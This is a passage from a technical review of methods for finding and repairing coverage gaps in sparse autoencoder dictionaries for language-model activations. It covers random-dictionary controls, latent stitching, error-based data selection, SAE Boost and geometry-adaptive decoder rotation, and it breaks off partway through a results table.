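| Test images | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.2% | 83.8% |
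| A newer set of similar photographs | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Sketches | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2% | 61.8% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 75.2% | 66.3% |

With equal supervision, the latents did slightly better on four of the sets, so the objection has some merit. On the last set they did nine percentage points worse, which looks like a real loss of information on an unfamiliar kind of image. But the classifier could use every latent at once, so these scores don't show whether any class has its own latent.

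A better way to test coverage is to compare one SAE's latents with another's. The SAEs in the Imagenette experiment fell short of the linear classifier even though they had trained on all ten classes, so such a shortfall doesn't mean the training data lacked something. When Zhang and colleagues removed the tench pictures from the training data, the score for tench dropped from 0.98 to 0.80. This drop is much more informative because both scores come from TopK latents selected with the same labels. In practice, a reference dictionary can replace the SAE trained with tench pictures, and the probe is then needed only to confirm that the network represents the concept.

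Another objection is that people choose the labels, and the network may divide things up differently. In Zhang and colleagues' first-letter experiment, a probe read the first letter from Gemma 2 2B's activations with 95.8% accuracy. They then looked at 36 SAEs and, for each letter, took the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. In only 5% of cases, at least 70% of the tokens that activated this latent started with the letter. The latent for "b", for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to a letter *near* the start of a token.

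Perhaps the network uses that looser concept, and the probe has assembled the exact one from several features. If so, nothing is missing from the dictionary. To test this, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the network can no longer name the first letter but keeps its other abilities. If that happens, and removing the latent's direction doesn't have the same effect, the exact concept is more likely to be a feature of the network.

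### Partly random dictionaries

A good match between a latent and a concept can also be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by training SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. There are three versions:

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- The *frozen encoder* has random weights for computing each latent's score, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
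- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with where it began.

The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary SAEs on most scores. With a JumpReLU SAE at an L0 of 160, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary training. The fully frozen versions explained only about 60%. In a test of interpretability, a language model described each latent and then used the description to predict which texts would activate it. With BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, the predictions were 88% accurate for the soft-frozen version and 90% for the ordinary one.

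The most relevant test for coverage picks the single best latent for each of several concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. At an L0 of 225, the best latents identified the concepts with an accuracy of 0.70 in both an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and the SAE with a frozen decoder. Accuracy was 0.65 in the SAE with a frozen encoder, and guessing would give 0.50. With about 74,000 latents in each dictionary, some will track almost any broad concept fairly well.

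These SAEs are still partly trained. Even when the decoder is frozen, the encoder can learn when to switch each latent on. A soft-frozen direction can also turn by up to 37 degrees, which allows a lot of learning but is seldom enough to match a particular feature. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so if the 74,000 starting directions are spread evenly, the closest one to a given feature has a cosine of only about 0.1 with it, an angle of 84 degrees. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.68. With a cut-off of 0.7, such a dictionary would therefore have a coverage gap at nearly every feature, even though it explains 79% of the variance and its latents look interpretable.

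A plausible description and a moderately accurate latent are therefore not enough to show that a dictionary covers a concept. A simple control is to run the same search on a partly random dictionary of the same size and L0. If the best latent in that dictionary does nearly as well as the best one in the trained dictionary, the match is weak evidence of coverage. This control does not undermine every positive result. For example, the single latent for tench was far more selective than the latents in these benchmarks.

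### Borrowing latents from another dictionary

All of these tests require someone to suspect a particular concept and collect labels for it. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask describe a test that needs no labels. They insert latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, one at a time, and check whether the reconstruction improves.

Suppose the smaller dictionary leaves an error $e$ on some activation, and the inserted latent adds strength $z$ along a direction $d$ of length 1. The new error is $e - z\,d$, so the squared error changes by

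$$\lVert e - z\,d \rVert_2^2 - \lVert e \rVert_2^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(d \cdot e)$$

In the three-dimensional example, the dictionary has no latent along the third axis. If a feature along that axis has strength 2, the error is (0, 0, 2), and inserting the right latent changes the squared error by $4 - 8 = -4$. If the dictionary already reconstructed the feature perfectly, the inserted latent would add it a second time and raise the squared error by 4.

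The test can also miss a partial gap. Suppose the latent contributes 2 and other latents already supply 60% of the feature. The error along that axis is then 0.8, and inserting the latent raises the squared error by $4 - 3.2 = 0.8$. On any single activation, the error falls only if more than half of what the latent contributes was missing, so a concept that existing latents imitate fairly well will look covered.

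Bussmann and Leask tested this on GPT-2 with a dictionary of 768 latents and another of 1,536. They sorted the larger dictionary's latents by their highest cosine with any direction in the smaller one:

| Highest cosine | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Almost all of the latents without a close counterpart lowered the error. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.35 and concerned words such as "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than when it was inactive, and the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher. Inserting all 657 latents from the first row together reduced the error by almost 10%.

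The 281 latents with close counterparts also lowered the error, so a lower error alone does not prove that a latent is new. An extra active latent will often improve a reconstruction somewhat. Bussmann and Leask later combined latents from dictionaries of several sizes and got better reconstructions, but with a much higher L0. A combined dictionary of 1,425 latents had an L0 of 53, compared with 35 for an ordinary one of about the same size. A reader of the post advised judging error and L0 together. Bussmann and Leask describe the 0.7 threshold as somewhat arbitrary.

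Their two dictionaries learned from the same kind of text, so the test found what the smaller one lacked because of its size. To look for gaps on a new kind of text, one could insert latents from a reference dictionary into the dictionary under test. The error needs measuring only on target tokens where the inserted latent fires, because the latent changes nothing elsewhere. This keeps a rare latent's effect from being lost in the average. As a control, one could insert latents from a second dictionary trained on the original text and count how many also lower the error.

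The test can find only concepts the other dictionary has learned. If a drug is too rare to get a latent in either dictionary, inserting latents will not reveal the gap. Someone who suspects such a gap has to go back to collecting labels.

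## Using the errors to choose data and train new latents

Researchers can also use errors to help repair a dictionary without first naming the concepts it misses. If the dictionary reconstructs an input badly because it lacks a latent, training on more inputs of that kind should produce one. Researchers can use the errors to select training data or train new latents on the errors themselves.

### The active-learning loop

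In machine learning, *active learning* means using a model's current performance to decide what to train it on next. For a sparse dictionary, the procedure would be:

1. Run the network on a large pool of target text and calculate the dictionary's error on every activation.
2. Add the activations with the highest errors to the training data.
3. Train the dictionary further on the enlarged set.
4. Measure the error on target documents from outside the pool, and repeat the loop while it keeps falling.

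Selection could help a lot because it makes rare features more common in the training data, and dictionaries learn common features first, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also argues. Suppose a feature occurs once in a million tokens, and every token that contains it is among the 1% with the largest errors. If we select that 1%, the feature occurs once in 10,000 tokens.

No published work seems to test the full loop on a language model's SAE, although an informal test could exist on a forum. The closest controlled experiment selects activations by diversity instead of error. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for three language models on 1%, 5% or 10% of a stream of 500 million activations. They chose the activations either at random or by *farthest-point sampling*, which repeatedly adds the activation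 farthest from those already selected.

Random selection generally gave better reconstructions than farthest-point sampling. In one comparison of ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, the SAE trained with random selection recovered 99.3% of the loss, and the one trained with farthest-point sampling recovered 98.5%. The second SAE therefore left about twice as much loss unrecovered, though it also used 7% fewer latents per activation. However, farthest-point sampling produced latents that were easier to describe in 79% of matched comparisons.

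Farthest-point sampling favours long activations. At the smallest budget, the selected activations from Gemma were 29% longer than average. Selecting by squared error would probably have a similar bias, because doubling an activation's length quadruples its squared error if the relative error stays the same. Dividing each squared error by the activation's squared length would reduce this bias.

Ghosh and colleagues tested average performance on general text, a measure that favours random selection. A dictionary trained on the worst errors might have a higher average error but still cover more rare features. Step 4 should therefore also measure the share of tokens with very high errors.

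The loop needs two controls. The first is to test the retrained dictionary on new documents, because the original dictionary's worst tokens depend partly on its random initialization, and almost any retrained dictionary will do better on them. The second is to train another dictionary on the same number of randomly chosen target activations and compare the two, which shows whether selecting by error helped.

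Latents trained on too little data can also easily look new. Ghosh and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 5 million activations, and only 2.2% of its latents closely matched a latent in the dictionary trained on all 500 million. With 50 million activations, 28.9% did. If each round of the loop uses a small set of activations, many latents may look new for this reason alone.

### Restarting dead latents

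Ordinary SAE training already includes a small version of this loop. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) restart dead latents from inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. For each dead latent, they draw an input with probability proportional to the square of its loss and point the latent in that input's direction. If four inputs have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, they draw the last one about 89% of the time.

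Gao and colleagues instead train dead latents on the left-over error. The two methods can start a latent in quite different directions. In the three-dimensional example, suppose the activation (2, 0, 2) contains a familiar feature along the first axis and a missing one along the third. Restarting a latent from the whole activation gives the direction (0.71, 0, 0.71), a mixture of the two features, while the error, (0, 0, 2), points along the missing feature. But if the missing feature overlaps with an existing latent, the error can point the wrong way. If the activation (1.2, 0, 1.6) contains only such a feature, the whole activation gives the right direction.

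Further training can correct a poor starting direction if the missing feature occurs in enough different combinations.

Both methods normally use the dictionary's original training text, but one could also apply them to target text. Dead latents are useful spare capacity because changing them doesn't disturb the live ones. However, restarting thousands of latents from the worst inputs might leave many of them representing the same feature. Clustering the inputs and drawing a few from each cluster would spread the latents across more features.

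### Growing the dictionary

If a dictionary has no spare latents, new ones can be added. *Neurogenesis-Inspired Dictionary Learning* (Garg, Rish and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do this for data that change over time. For each batch of inputs, the method calculates the correlation between the inputs and their reconstructions. If the correlation is below a threshold, the method adds random new directions in proportion to one minus the correlation. With a maximum of 50 per batch, a correlation of 0.6 would add 20. Training then adjusts the directions, and a penalty removes those that contribute little.

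This method did considerably better than a fixed-size dictionary on changing streams of images and text, but Garg and colleagues didn't use activations from a language model. They found the largest benefits when each direction had few nonzero numbers and each input used fairly many directions. In SAEs, the numbers in each direction are usually mostly nonzero and each input uses few directions, so the advantage may not carry over.

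In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) use errors to build dictionaries for language models. ITDA replaces the trained encoder with a search called matching pursuit, which finds the dictionary entry that best matches an activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder, up to a fixed number of entries. If the squared error is still above a threshold $\tau$, ITDA adds the activation, scaled to length 1, as a new entry. Lowering $\tau$ gives a larger dictionary with smaller errors.

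Building an ITDA dictionary takes about 1% of the tokens needed to train an SAE. On two Pythia models, ITDA reconstructions preserved the network's predictions about as well as SAE reconstructions did, or slightly worse. On Gemma 2 2B, they did substantially worse. One possible reason is that each dictionary entry is a whole activation, which may mix many features.

ITDA could help find gaps in a dictionary, although Leask and colleagues didn't test whether it can repair one for a new domain. The method can start from an existing dictionary, and it labels each new entry with the prompt and token that produced it. Someone could build a dictionary on general text, run the method on clinical notes, and compare how many entries it adds per thousand tokens with the rate on fresh general text. If it added entries three times as often on clinical notes, the labels would show which passages were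 responsible.

### Giving hard examples more weight

Instead of selecting the worst examples, one can keep every example and change the weights. *Tilted risk* replaces the average loss over $N$ examples with

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_t = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

where $t$ is the *tilt*. In each training step, example $i$ then has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{t\,\mathcal{L}_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\mathcal{L}_j}}$$

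With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, an ordinary average gives the last example 25% of the weight. A tilt of 0.1 gives it 33%, and a tilt of 1 gives it 95%. The effect depends on the scale of the activations. If the activations were ten times as long, the squared errors would be a hundred times as large, and a tilt of 0.01 would have the effect that a tilt of 1 had before. A tilt that works for one network can therefore be far too strong for another.

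*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) tested tilted risk on SAEs with only 64 latents, using a million-parameter language model trained on TinyStories. The tilt was a billion, so nearly every training step depended on the single worst example in the batch. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. The latents' directions were also more spread out, with 40 principal components needed to account for their variation, up from 21.

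That is the hoped-for result, but the experiment is far from normal use because, with an L0 of 16, a quarter of the latents were active at once. An extreme tilt could also hurt training on text with massive activations or corrupted passages, where the example with the highest error in a batch may contain nothing useful to learn.

### Retrieving text for a domain

Muhamed and colleagues also adapted a larger SAE, with 16,384 latents, for Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B. They wanted latents for physics but assumed that a user would have little physics text. They started with a *seed* sample of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers and searched OpenWebText for related passages until they had 13.9 million tokens. The SAE had already been trained on OpenWebText, so this made physics a larger share of its training data without adding a new source.

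They compared three ways of choosing passages:

- Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the seed and gives rare words more weight.
- Dense retrieval converts passages into vectors and picks those closest to the seed.
- TracIn reranks the results of either search by estimating how much training on each passage would reduce the SAE's loss on the seed.

TracIn uses the gradients of the SAE's loss. A small training step on passage $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on the seed $z'$ by approximately

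$$-\eta\;\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z')$$

A passage with a large positive dot product should therefore be useful training data. A high error alone doesn't give it a high score.

Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE on each selection and measured how well the network predicted physics papers from the reconstructions. All the selections did better than a control fine-tuned on OpenWebText as a whole. Dense retrieval beat keyword search, and reranking gave a small further improvement. Keyword search did much worse on physics text written as instructions, a format absent from the seed. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on the papers but worsened them on the instructions, probably because the SAE learned the papers' layout along with their physics.

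To check for rare concepts, they multiplied each latent's direction by the network's output matrix and listed the ten tokens it promoted most. After training on data chosen by dense retrieval, these lists included more of the rare tokens in physics papers than after training on all of OpenWebText. Many of these tokens were physics terms. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, since a latent that promotes a word may not represent the concept behind it.

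Adding tilted risk seemed to improve coverage of rare tokens further. But the researchers scaled each dictionary's total coverage to 1 for that comparison, so a dictionary that only lost latents for common tokens would also have looked better. Tilting also produced broader latents that were easier to describe. These may help detect that something unusual is present, but each rare concept is less likely to have its own latent.

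A gap that the researchers created on purpose provides more direct evidence. In SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, they kept only 4,096 of 32,768 latents. They then fine-tuned the SAEs on 8 million tokens, which they had retrieved using five short biographies as the seed. The test used a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses in a dataset where all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers switched off latents linked to gender and measured the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set. These are the results for the group with the lowest accuracy:

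| Dictionary | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| One-eighth of the latents | 48.6% | 78.8% |

Fine-tuning made up for the damage from removing seven-eighths of the latents. The experiment had no control fine-tuned on general text, so it is unclear how much the choice of text contributed. The benefit for the full dictionary also depended on the procedure, and was small when the researchers retrained the classifier after switching off the latents. Accuracy was then 89.0% with the original dictionary and 89.5% with the fine-tuned one. The benefit for the reduced dictionary remained large after retraining, with accuracy of 57.1% without fine-tuning and 88.5% with it.

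This kind of retrieval requires someone to know which domain matters and provide examples. The full loop would be more useful for unexpected gaps because it starts from the errors alone.

### Training new latents on the error

Fine-tuning a whole dictionary can spoil latents that already work. *SAE Boost*, the method that Koriagin and colleagues propose, leaves the old dictionary unchanged and trains a second SAE on its error. The second SAE takes in the activation $x$ and produces

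$$\hat{e}(x) = W'_{\text{dec}}\;\sigma(W'_{\text{enc}}\,x + b'_{\text{enc}})$$

Training makes $\hat{e}(x)$ as close as possible to $x - \hat{x}$, and the final reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}(x)$. The second decoder has no constant term, so the final reconstruction equals $\hat{x}$ when no new latent fires.

For each domain, Koriagin and colleagues trained 1,024 new latents on a billion tokens, with an average of five active per token. They measured explained variance on separate test sets:

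| Text | Qwen SAE | With new latents | Llama Scope | With new latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

On Russian, the new latents for Qwen removed about half of the reconstruction error, and the network's loss with the reconstructions spliced in fell from 4.72 to 2.06. Explained variance on Japanese improved even more, from 0.348 to 0.695. On general text, no single set of new latents changed explained variance by more than 0.004. Using the chemistry, Russian and UN latents together lowered it from 0.719 to about 0.713 for the Qwen SAE and kept nearly all of the gain in each domain.

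Fine-tuning the whole Qwen SAE worked better on the domains but badly damaged its performance elsewhere:

| Fine-tuned on | Explained variance in the domain | Explained variance on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.837 | 0.448 |
| Russian | 0.829 | 0.517 |
| UN debates | 0.850 | 0.515 |

If we use these fully fine-tuned SAEs as reference dictionaries, SAE Boost removed 72% of the excess error on Russian, 55% on chemistry and 52% on UN debates, with almost no loss on general text. On UN debates, it also balanced domain and general scores better than fine-tuning on mixtures of the two kinds of text did.

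A separate SAE may not be essential. Koriagin and colleagues also tried adding 1,024 latents to the old dictionary and training only those. This explained slightly more variance than SAE Boost on chemistry (0.726) and Russian (0.741) and the same amount on UN debates, but with more latents active. The similarity makes sense because, with the old latents frozen, new ones can lower the loss only by accounting for what the old ones miss. The main advantage of SAE Boost is probably that its latents don't compete with the old ones to be active.

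Koriagin and colleagues also copied the 1,024 latents that changed most during full fine-tuning into the original dictionary. The resulting dictionary explained only 0.505 of the variance on Russian. Full fine-tuning probably works through coordinated changes to many latents, so copying a small selection of them achieves little.

SAE Boost needs a lot of data. When Koriagin and colleagues used fewer than 100 million tokens, the new latents reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%. The loss nearly disappeared after about 200 million tokens. Many people who need to repair a dictionary have far less target text than that.

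The textbook experiment mentioned earlier used only 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. It compared fine-tuning a general SAE, training a small SAE directly on the textbooks, and training a small SAE on the general SAE's error. Training on the error preserved the network's predictions slightly less well but produced the most distinctive latents. The experiment measured novelty by each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the general SAE. By this measure, latents trained on the error were much more novel than fine-tuned ones, and they also fired more rarely on web text. In a blind comparison using mathematics textbooks, raters judged the error-trained latents more specific to mathematics than latents trained directly on the textbooks.

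Koriagin and colleagues likewise found that the SAE Boost latents were less similar to the old latents than the other methods' latents were. For a latent about hydrogen chemistry, the three closest old latents concerned personal relationships, uses of compounds and synthetic processes. It seems unlikely that any of these already represented hydrogen.

But some of this dissimilarity comes from the method. The old latents already account for much of what lies along their own directions, so a latent trained on the error tends to point elsewhere. For the activation (1.2, 0, 1.6), the first latent and a new one trained on the error would together give a perfect reconstruction, but the new latent's cosine with the true feature is only 0.8. If we require a cosine of 0.9, the coverage gap remains even though the reconstruction error is zero.

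### The effect of extra active latents

SAE Boost adds about five active latents per token in each domain, and a higher L0 normally improves reconstruction. The best control would be to lower the old dictionary's thresholds until five more of its latents fired per token. Koriagin and colleagues didn't run this control, but other results suggest that the extra latents explain only a small part of the gain.

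Full fine-tuning raised explained variance on Russian text from 0.455 to 0.829 while L0 fell from 57 to 50. The old dictionary's main problem was evidently that it fit the text poorly.

Varying the number of new latents active on UN debates gives further evidence:

| New latents active in training | Total L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 61 | 0.774 |
| 10 | 66 | 0.781 |
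| 20 | 76 | 0.788 |
| 50 | 106 | 0.798 |

The first five latents add 0.081, and the next 45 add only 0.024. The most useful latents come first, so these gains don't show what five more of the *old* latents would have added.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) allows a rough estimate. In its TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduced the squared error from 1.35 to 0.89. If the error follows a power law between those points, 10% more active latents reduce it by about 3%. Applying this to the Qwen SAE gives:

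| Text | Gain expected from higher L0 | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.013 | 0.145 |
| Russian | 0.014 | 0.270 |
| UN debates | 0.008 | 0.081 |

Higher L0 would then account for about 5–10% of the gains. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because its rate comes from different SAEs, trained separately at each value of $k$. Even then, higher L0 would leave at least about 80% of each gain unexplained.

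In the same experiments, raising L0 to improve reconstruction also made the latents for rare features less reliable on paraphrases. Their sensitivity fell by an average of 15 percentage points as $k$ rose from 32 to 128.

A second SAE might also improve reconstruction on any text, whether or not the old dictionary has a gap specific to that text. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) trained eight SAEs in sequence on the same general text, each on the error left by the previous ones. For Gemma 2 2B, the eight together explained 99.5% of the variance, compared with 94.8% for a single SAE with the same total number of latents and, according to the paper, comparable sparsity.

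To measure how much of the Russian gain is specific to Russian, one could train another 1,024 latents on the old SAE's error on general text and test them on Russian. The difference between the two sets' gains on Russian would be the part due to the choice of training text. That part is probably large, because the Russian latents brought no improvement on general text.

### Errors that no latent can learn

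The most serious objection to selecting data by error is that the largest errors may come from noise, or from structure that a sparse dictionary can't represent. Larger dictionaries tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that many of these tokens are hard to reconstruct. Training on them could use up latents for little benefit.

Suppose a pool contains a million tokens. A missing feature causes a squared error of 6 on 1,000 of them, and dense noise causes a squared error of 10 on another 20,000. If all other tokens have lower errors, selecting the worst 10,000 picks only noisy tokens. Tilted risk has the same problem. With a tilt of 1, and ignoring the sparsity penalty, each noisy token gets about 55 times the weight of a token with the missing feature.

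SAE Boost answers part of this objection. Its new latents removed 26–50% of the Qwen SAE's error on separate test text, so a large part of the error in a new domain can be learned. But Koriagin and colleagues trained on all the domain text, not just the tokens with the highest error. Their result is an average, and those tokens may still be the hardest to learn.

One response is to rank tokens by the *linear* error, $\lVert Bx + c \rVert_2^2$, which should leave out some of the noise. If a linear map predicted all of the missing feature's error in the example but only 30% of the noise's squared length, the tokens with the missing feature would score 6 and rank above the others, which would score 3.

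The evidence for ranking examples by linear error is modest. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that an SAE trained on the nonlinear error did only slightly worse than one trained on the linear error. It should have done far worse if the nonlinear error were mostly noise, so ranking by linear error might discard useful examples. It would also keep any dense noise that a linear map can predict.

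Comparing maps fitted to the training text and the target text, as proposed earlier, might work better. The score for each token would be

$$\lVert (B_T - B_S)\,x + c_T - c_S \rVert_2^2$$

Dense structure that causes the same linear error in both kinds of text would cancel out, as the old gap did in the four-dimensional example. The score would still include noise specific to the target text.

A more direct approach is to measure what a dictionary can learn. One could train a small SAE on the errors from half of the target documents, then apply it to the other half and select the tokens whose error fell most. Noise with no repeated pattern would score poorly, because learning it on some documents wouldn't help with others. TracIn uses a similar idea but measures improvement on a seed that someone has chosen. A small SAE may itself miss the rarest features, so tokens with a high error and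 no improvement would still be worth checking.

The test with *SynthSAEBench* activations proposed earlier for firing rates could also compare these rules. The pool would include activations with features left out of the original training data, and other activations with strong noise. Each rule would select the same number of activations for further training, with random selection as the control. The best rule would be the one that recovered the most missing features, even if another reduced the average error more.

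## Whether the dictionary is misaligned rather than incomplete

Most of the repairs so far add latents or train the dictionary further. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that new inputs change the directions along which the activations are largest, so the dictionary's directions no longer fit. If they are right, rotating the existing directions might be enough.

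### The active subspace and the faithfulness gap

The argument starts from the *second moment* of the activations:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[x x^\top\right]$$

For any unit vector $u$, $u^\top G u$ is the average squared size of the activations along $u$, called their *energy* in that direction. Unlike variance, energy is computed without subtracting the average activation. The eigenvectors of $G$ are perpendicular directions, ranked by their energies $g_1 \ge g_2 \ge \dots \ge g_n$. The first $r$ of them span the *active subspace*.

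Write $\Pi_S$ for the projection onto the training text's active subspace and $\Pi_T$ for the projection onto the target's. A projection keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace and removes the rest. Lim and colleagues summarise the dictionary in a similar way. They take the $r$ main directions of its decoder matrix (its top left singular vectors) and write $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ for the projection onto those. The *faithfulness gap* is the distance between the dictionary's projection and the target's:

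$$D(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) = \lVert \Pi_T - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 when the two subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ when they are at right angles.

Lim and colleagues prove two propositions about it. The first limits how far the active subspace can turn:

$$D(\Pi_S) \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{g_r^S - g_{r+1}^S}\,\lVert G_T - G_S \rVert_F$$

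The superscript $S$ marks energies on the training text. If the second moment changes little and the energy drops clearly after the $r$-th direction, the subspace spanned by the first $r$ directions can't rotate much. This result applies to the dictionary only if its main directions are close to the training text's.

The second proposition concerns the *projection loss*, $L(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \Pi x\rVert_2^2$, averaged over target activations. No projection onto $r$ dimensions loses less than $\Pi_T$, and the dictionary's excess over that minimum lies between two multiples of the squared gap:

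$$\frac{g_r - g_{r+1}}{2}\,D(\Pi_{\text{dec}})^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) - L(\Pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{g_1 - g_n}{2}\,D(\Pi_{\text{dec}})^2$$

Suppose each target activation has two numbers, with energy 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and $r = 1$. If the dictionary's main direction is 30 degrees off the first axis, the gap is $\sqrt{2}\sin 30° = 0.71$. That direction captures $4\cos^2 30° + \sin^2 30° = 3.25$ of the total energy of 5, so the projection loses 1.75. Projecting onto the first axis would lose 1, so the excess is 0.75. Both bounds also equal $\tfrac{3}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

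With more dimensions, the bounds can be far apart. For example, if the energies are 1,000, 2 and 1 and $r = 2$, a dictionary that covers the second and third axes has an excess loss of 999, while one that covers the first and third has an excess loss of 1. Both have a gap of 1.41. Massive activations produce energies this uneven, so the same gap can come with a very large or very small excess loss.

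### Moving features or a changing mixture

If features are fixed directions and the network is unchanged, new text can't turn a feature. The second moment is then

$$G = \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}[v_i v_j]\; w_i w_j^\top$$

and new text changes only the averages $\mathbb{E}[v_i v_j]$, which depend on how often features occur, how strong they are and which occur together. The active subspace can therefore turn while every $w_j$ stays where it was.

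For example, suppose a dictionary has a latent for each of two perpendicular features, and several more latents close to the first. The features have energies of 4 and 1 in the training text, and 1 and 4 in the target text. With $r = 1$, the active subspace turns by 90 degrees, and the gap rises from about 0 to its maximum of 1.41. But the dictionary still has the right latent for each feature, so turning its directions would make it worse.

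Conversely, the dictionary can lack a latent for a rare feature even though the faithfulness gap is zero. A feature with strength 2 that occurs on one token in 1,000 contributes an energy of only $0.001 \times 4 = 0.004$, which is normally far too little to bring its direction into the active subspace.

Misalignment is a more natural diagnosis after fine-tuning, which can rotate the network's feature directions. Lim and colleagues instead tested unchanged networks on new inputs.

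### Turning and refitting the decoder

Their repair, the *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer* (GAE), changes the decoder and leaves the encoder frozen. It needs about 2,048 target activations and no labels:

1. Estimate the target's second moment and find its $r$ main directions.
2. Project every dictionary direction onto the dictionary's own $r$ main directions, then rotate the result into the target's active subspace. Among the possible rotations, choose the one that keeps the directions closest to the originals.
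3. Run the frozen encoder to get the strengths $z_i$ for each sampled activation $x_i$, and refit the decoder.

With $\widetilde{W}$ for the rotated directions, the third step minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - W z_i - b \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_g \lVert (I - \Pi_T)W \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_p \lVert W - \widetilde{W} \rVert_F^2$$

The first penalty discourages directions from leaving the active subspace, and the second discourages them from moving away from their rotated positions. A formula gives the minimum directly, so once the settings are chosen, the repair takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B. Retraining took 39 minutes and about four hours, respectively.

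In the two-dimensional example, the rotation moves the dictionary's direction onto the first axis and removes the excess loss of 0.75. Lim and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but only for the projection loss after step 2 and assuming that the sample gives the right active subspace.

The first test of the repair used a small artificial network with 256 hidden units and 8 outputs, and gradually rotated and rescaled the pattern of variation in its inputs. The unadapted SAE's gap and reconstruction error both grew steadily. With the repair, the gap stayed near zero and the error hardly rose. However, the training inputs varied equally in every direction, so the shift introduced no new direction. The experiment shows that the repair handles a changed mixture of directions, but it couldn't have exposed a missing feature. Even at the largest shift, a better choice of subspace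 could have removed only about 31% of the projection loss.

### Results on language models

Lim and colleagues then used three kinds of real text: web pages collected after the networks' training ended (FineWeb), company financial filings (Edgar), and prompts that tend to make models hallucinate (HaluEval). They tested TopK SAEs and *transcoders*, which have the same form as SAEs but read a sublayer's input and predict its output.

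Their main score, *normalized comprehensiveness*, measures what happens to the target token's score (its logit, $\ell$) when they remove the top 32 latents from the reconstruction:

$$\text{nComp} = \frac{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{top 32 removed}}}{\lvert \ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{all removed}} \rvert}$$

If the logit is 10 with all latents, 4 without the top 32 and 2 without any, the result is $6/8 = 0.75$. These are the results for SAEs, where higher is better:

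| Method | GPT-2: FineWeb | Edgar | HaluEval | Pythia: FineWeb | Edgar | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.796 | 0.667 | 1.134 | 1.536 | 1.690 | 1.425 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.802 | 0.687 | 1.155 | 1.618 | 1.832 | 1.880 |
| Retraining | 0.856 | 0.797 | 1.276 | 1.681 | 1.848 | 1.855 |
| SAE Boost | 0.786 | 0.650 | 1.243 | 1.451 | 1.598 | 1.830 |
| FaithfulSAE | 0.760 | 0.683 | 1.082 | 1.642 | 1.769 | 1.678 |
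| GAE | 0.871 | 0.809 | 1.303 | 1.677 | 1.946 | 1.885 |

They also measured how far the spliced loss differed from the original loss, in nats:

| Method | GPT-2: FineWeb | Edgar | HaluEval | Pythia: FineWeb | Edgar | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.0185 | 0.0089 | 0.0406 | 0.0216 | 0.0170 | 0.0252 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0015 | 0.0068 | 0.0218 | 0.0216 | 0.0131 | 0.0174 |
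| Retraining | 0.0375 | 0.0065 | 0.0300 | 0.0563 | 0.0261 | 0.0209 |
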